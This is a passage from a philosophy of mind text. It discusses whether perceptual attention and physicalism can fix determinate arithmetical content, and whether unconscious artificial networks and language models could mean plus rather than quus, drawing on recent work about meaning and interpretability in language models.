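The second objection is much weaker when applied to arithmetic. Suppose Mary looks at three rocks and it is indeterminate whether she is conscious of their black shells or their red cores. There are three shells and three cores, so either way she has a reason to believe there are three things in front of her. If her community learns to count and add as Karl's did, its plus sign will follow the same simple rule. A tracking theorist might therefore leave some facts about colour experience unsettled and still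 explain why Ann means plus.

But counting does depend on which things one is conscious of, because three rabbits have a great many undetached parts. White, in *Attention, Gestalt Principles, and the Determinacy of Perceptual Content*, agrees with Pautz that thoughts get their determinacy at least partly from perception and not from cognitive phenomenology. He points out that Quine's problem also arises for perception of the simplest shapes, since we can ask whether you see a circle, a temporary stage of a circle or a set of arcs. If sensory content is basic, as Pautz thinks, the question has no further answer. White tries to say more by examining attention.

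In a 2004 experiment by Carrasco and colleagues, people kept their eyes on a point between two striped patches after a brief cue had drawn their attention to one side or to the centre. They had to report which way the stripes ran in the patch with the higher contrast. They tended to overestimate the contrast of a patch when the cue had drawn their attention to it, and the researchers concluded that attention changes how things look. Beck and Schneider argued in 2017 that attention only makes a patch more salient, and that people choose the salient one when the task forces them to choose. When experimenters asked only whether the two patches had the same contrast, attention made no difference to the answers.

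White thinks attention helps to determine content on both interpretations. Attention binds features such as colour and shape as features of one thing. You can see an ambiguous drawing as a duck or as a rabbit depending on how you attend to it, and White suggests that how you attend to a real rabbit can likewise help to make your experience one of a rabbit and not of its undetached parts. This is convincing for the difference between a rabbit and its nose. It is less clear that attending to a whole rabbit differs from attending to all its undetached parts together, since both fill the same outline and move in the same way.

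White denies that attention affects perceptual content without help from consciousness. A physicalist doesn't have to settle this. If attention fixes content because of how it makes things look, she can say that how things look is physical. If it does so as a mechanism in the brain, she doesn't need to mention how things look. In either case, if attention makes Ann perceive three whole shells and not their parts, physical facts could give her the beliefs about small numbers that Pautz's later stages start from. She could then learn to count and add without any feeling of plus, and naturalness would have to rule out quus.

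## Whether an artificial network without experience would lack determinate content

If physical facts can make Ann mean plus without any feeling of plus, perhaps they can also make a machine mean plus although it feels nothing at all. Imagine an artificial neural network, a program made up of many simple units that pass numbers to one another. It does sums correctly and has no experience. Someone might use physicalism to argue that its content is as determinate as Ann's:

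1. If physicalism is true, consciousness adds nothing to the physical facts.
2. So consciousness adds nothing that could fix what a state is about.
3. So a network without consciousness lacks nothing that could fix what its states are about.

Line 3 doesn't follow. Line 1 means only that Ann's experience isn't a further fact beyond all the physical facts about her. A system without experience may still lack some of her physical features. A knot is nothing over and above the arrangement of a rope, but a straight rope still lacks the arrangement that lets a knotted one hold a boat.

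The argument would work if we could take away Ann's experience and leave everything physical about her the same. Dualists think this is possible, but they reject line 1. Physicalists accept line 1, but they think anything physically just like Ann, with the same past and surroundings, must have her experience. So if the network has no experience, it differs from Ann physically, and it lacks every physical property that is sufficient for experience. One of the properties it lacks may be what makes Ann's thought be about plus rather than quus.

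A network's lack of experience doesn't by itself show that its content is indeterminate. If only conscious things could have the content-fixing property, the network lacks it. If unconscious things could have it too, we would have to examine the network to find out whether it does. Physicalism doesn't settle which of these is the case.

### A brain, a silicon copy and a language model

The theories of experience have different implications for different machines. One machine could be a silicon system with the same functional organisation as Ann's brain, so that its parts affect one another, and respond to the world, just as hers do. Another could be a language model that takes in only text, so that its organisation is quite unlike Ann's. A language model is a network that learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text. Developers then train it further on sample conversations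 and on people's rankings of its answers, as Millière and Buckner (2026) explain in *The Philosophy of Language Models*.

The table shows whether each system determinately thinks of plus, assuming that Ann does. On every theory except primitivism, Ann's experience fixes her content.

| Theory | Ann's brain | Silicon system with Ann's organisation | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural identity | Yes. Her brain has the neural property that is the experience of thinking of plus. | Not in Ann's way, because silicon lacks that neural property. Yes if something else can also fix content. | The same as for the silicon system, for the same reason. |
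| Functional reduction | Yes. One of her states plays the right role. | Yes. One of its states plays the same role. | Unsettled. A different organisation may or may not include a state with that role. |
| Dualism | Yes. A law of nature gives her the experience. | Yes if the laws link experience to organisation, no if they link it only to neurons. | It depends on the laws. If they give it no experience, no, because the physical facts leave content open. |
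| Primitivism | Yes. She has the primitive property of thinking of plus. | Unsettled. Nothing tells us which systems have the property, and lacking experience doesn't exclude it. | Unsettled, for the same reason. |

The neural identity theory implies that neither machine has Ann's experience, although one of them does everything she does. But it doesn't rule out their having other experiences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if experience grounds content, different experiences could ground the same content. So a silicon system might have an experience, identical to some property of silicon, that is also about plus. A neural theorist who denies this has to explain why such an experience would require neurons.

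A functionalist will object to calling the silicon system unconscious, because she thinks that having Ann's organisation is having Ann's experience. It matters whether that organisation includes the system's history. On theories like Dretske's, a state's function depends on its history, so a silicon system assembled yesterday might lack content that Ann has. For the language model, the functionalist needs to examine the actual network. According to *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems* (2025), computational theories of consciousness have implications for machines that can be investigated empirically. Researchers would still have to find out which role constitutes thinking of plus.

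Some views don't fit neatly into the table. *Which AI's Might be Conscious, and Why it Matters*, a guest post on Daily Nous, claims that whether a non-biological system can be conscious depends on physical details of its implementation, specifically on patterns of matter and energy that involve quantum coherence. If so, one silicon system with Ann's organisation could be conscious while another is not.

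Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, set the dualist and primitivist theories aside. They say these theories may allow language models to represent things, but that it is difficult to say whether an AI could have primitive representational or phenomenal properties. That seems right, and a primitivist has no reason to deny that a system has primitive representational properties just because it has no experience. Only the dualist can infer indeterminate content directly from the absence of experience, because she accepts Openness, which a physicalist who believes in determinate content has to reject.

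### What would show that the network does worse

The network's content is less determinate than Ann's if some reinterpretation fits everything that bears on the network's content, while something about Ann rules out the same reinterpretation of her. Showing this requires identifying the feature that rules it out in Ann's case, then showing that the network lacks that feature and that nothing else in the network rules out the reinterpretation.

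Without a further premise, we cannot conclude that an artificial network lacks determinate content because it is not conscious. Phenomenal fixing implies that an experience like Ann's is enough for thinking of plus, but not that such an experience is necessary. Similarly, heavy rain is enough to make a garden wet, but a garden can also be wet because someone watered it.

Moderate phenomenal intentionalism supplies a further premise, since it implies that all content comes at least partly from conscious states. It covers only actual states, but these include the states of real language models. It doesn't require the conscious states to belong to the network, though. On Kriegel's version, the ideal interpreter could ascribe thoughts about plus to a machine. Other versions require a connection to the subject's own conscious states, so they imply that the network has no content at all. But a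 physicalist needs a reason to extend the theory from people to machines. She can't say that physical ingredients are never sufficient for content, because she thinks that Ann's experience is physical and suffices.

She may not even be entitled to say that the network has no experience. *AI and Consciousness* describes how widely the leading scientific theories differ. In 2017 Stanislas Dehaene, the leading advocate of global workspace theory, and two collaborators claimed that a few straightforward changes could make self-driving cars conscious. Integrated information theory may imply that some current AI systems are already slightly conscious. Evidence about what models can report doesn't settle whether they have experience. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests its findings might count as evidence of access consciousness (the availability of information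 for reasoning and report), but says they do not directly bear on phenomenal consciousness.

Many arguments for indeterminacy in machines apply equally to people. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) uses the quus argument against the idea that a word's meaning consists in how people use it alongside other words, an idea the paper takes to be the basis for training language models. Any finite body of text containing "plus" is consistent with quus, but so are all the sums Ann has ever done. If something other than past use rules out quus for Ann, we have to ask whether the network has it too.

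Other examples involve ambiguity that testing can remove. *What Is It That You Don't Understand?* (2026) compares engineers to Quine's linguist, because a computer vision system's label "wolf" may designate snow. We can show the system a wolf on grass, or snow without a wolf, and see which gets the label. No picture could distinguish a rabbit from its undetached parts, so the wolf example shows only that the system learnt the wrong thing.

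Goldstein and Levinstein describe an experiment that offers a better comparison. Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained a network on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a twelve-hour clock, where 9 plus 5 is 2. The network at first memorised examples, but later switched to a general method that in effect places the numbers on a circle and adds by moving round it. Other networks learnt a different method for the same task.

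A memorised list and a general method can give the same answers to every question asked so far, but they differ inside, as Ann's and Bea's brains do. A network that only moves round the circle has nothing like Bea's extra check for enormous numbers, so if simplicity helps to show that Ann means plus, it can also help to show that this network is doing modular addition. A clock of fixed size also has only finitely many sums, so a rival interpretation can't differ only on numbers too big to reach. But the circle might still represent hours, remainders or turns of a wheel.

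Ann's thought about remainders is more determinate because she connects the numerals with counting, sharing out sweets and telling the time. The network does only this one task, so it has no such connections. This difference in determinacy comes from how little the network does, and we can identify it without asking whether the network is conscious. A language model does connect numerals with recipes, dates and prices, at least as they occur in text.

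Experiments on words for directions suggest what text alone may leave open. Goldstein and Levinstein report that Patel and Pavlick (2022) gave the language model GPT-3 grids of 0s containing a single 1, with a few sample answers that named the direction of the 1. The model could then name directions that weren't in the samples, even after the researchers had rotated the grids so that the words no longer matched our use of "left" and "right". So the model had learnt how directions are related to one another, but those relations fit a rotated world as well as ours until some examples connect them with a particular grid. People's eyes and hands connect "left" with one side of the body. This difference is a reason to think that a text-only model's words for directions are less determinate than ours, unless something else makes up for the missing connections. Human writers might do so, since the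 model is trained on their words.

Pautz's account of belief gives a reason, based on experience, to think that a network without experience would have less determinate content than we do. On his view, Karl's beliefs about three shells start from his seeing them, and the network has no such starting point. But Williams builds the same starting point out of tracking states. If Williams is right, a network could have it too, given a camera and a suitable training history, both of which we could describe without mentioning experience. So someone who relies on Pautz's account to show that the network's content is less determinate has to defend Pautz's view of sensory experience against Williams.

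### Meaning and intention in recent work on language models

Little of the work on language models from 2025 and 2026 directly addresses the inference from physicalism to parity. Much of it is about whether the models' sentences mean anything, and consciousness is often not the main issue. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that these sentences are meaningless because literal meaning requires certain intentions that language models can't plausibly have. This argument might connect meaning with experience if intentions require consciousness, but that is an additional claim.

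One major reply, which Millière and Buckner describe, is that words refer because of a chain of uses that leads back to when people first introduced them. You can talk about Aristotle although you have never met him, because others passed his name on to you, and a language model's words may refer in the same way. Kripke thought that each speaker in the chain must intend to use the name as the previous speaker did, so defenders of the reply have to address this requirement. Koch (2025) suggests that the design of language models takes the place of such intentions, because it makes them continue past usage. Pepp (2025) thinks that mechanical repetition can be enough. Borg (2025) thinks that a model's outputs have meaning because they depend on the linguistic community, but that the model lacks the original intentionality that agency or conscious understanding requires.

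If any of these philosophers is right, the plus sign in a language model's output can mean addition because it means addition when people write it. The output is then as determinate as human writing, even if consciousness makes human writing determinate. But the network's inner states could still be indeterminate between plus and quus, just as a parrot could utter a meaningful sentence without having a matching thought.

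In *Can There Be Meaning Without Conscious Experience?*, Masi (2026) grants that human feedback partly connects a model's symbols with the world, but thinks that such models still fall short of understanding. An earlier version was titled *No Consciousness? No Meaning (and no AGI!)*. Sassoli de Bianchi and Sassoli de Bianchi (2026) take the opposite view in *Understanding without Consciousness*. They argue that language models respond to the structure of meanings and not just to symbols, and so have genuine semantic intelligence without experience. They also claim that the same quantum-like mathematics describes human and artificial understanding. Even if they are right, this doesn't show that a model's content is as determinate as ours, because a structure can fit more than one assignment of content, as with the rotated grids.

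Krzanowski, in *Consciousness, normativity, and intrinsic meaning in large language models*, argues that being conscious would not be enough for a language model to mean anything. He imagines someone copying hieroglyphs. The copyist is conscious and has a goal, but this doesn't guarantee that he means anything by the signs. A phenomenal intentionalist can agree, because on her view only an experience of thinking of plus makes someone think of plus, and the copyist has no corresponding experience of understanding the hieroglyphs. The case still shows that proving a network is conscious wouldn't settle what it means.

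Others treat content and consciousness as separate questions. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) argues that our everyday practice gives us some reason to attribute knowledge, beliefs and desires to language models, as long as we understand these states undemandingly, but that we should be more cautious about attributing phenomenal consciousness. An undemanding notion of belief may not distinguish beliefs about plus from beliefs about quus, however. We can usefully say that a calculator "thinks" the battery is low without deciding exactly what content its state has. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) notes that some philosophers think knowledge and desire require phenomenal consciousness. They would reject even these modest attributions.

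### Whether unconscious states have content anyway

People seem to have unconscious states with content, such as the ones that help them hear "wheel" when a sound is missing. In *Recent Progress on Explaining Intentionality*, Piccinini argues that this rules out phenomenal intentionalism as a general theory. He would first explain unconscious content by the functional roles of inner states and how they track the environment, and bring in consciousness only where needed. If he is right, a network without experience could still have content.

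Mendelovici and Bourget reply in the comments that Piccinini may have changed the subject. They distinguish the "easy" problem of explaining what brain scientists call representation from the "hard" problem of explaining the aboutness we notice when we think that two plus two equals four. They allow that these might turn out to be the same thing, but want an argument for it. Showing that an unconscious state can be mistaken is not enough, they think, because things without genuine aboutness can be mistaken too.

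Millière and Buckner describe how researchers could look for such mistakes in a language model. Suppose the model writes a plural verb after a singular subject. Researchers can train a small program, called a probe, to tell from the model's inner states whether the subject is singular or plural. If the probe's output is "plural", and the model writes the right verb once researchers adjust the state so that the output becomes "singular", then the state probably carried the wrong information and caused the mistake. But Millière and Buckner add that we first need a theory of what the state is supposed to represent, so the test can't show which theory of content is true. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, also warn that reading beliefs off a model's internal states is too fragile unless we tie it to what the model does.

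A phenomenal intentionalist can say that a network's states lack content even if our unconscious states have it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Bourget argues that unconscious systems in the brain don't seem to represent anything when we imagine them removed from the organism. He concludes that their states get their content from the organism's conscious states. An unconscious network belongs to no such organism. But his intuition is harder to share about a language model, which can explain long division and find the mistakes in your working, than about an isolated piece of visual cortex, which does very little by itself. A physicalist who sides with Bourget also has to say which physical connections to conscious states give unconscious states their content, and why no connections within the network could do so.
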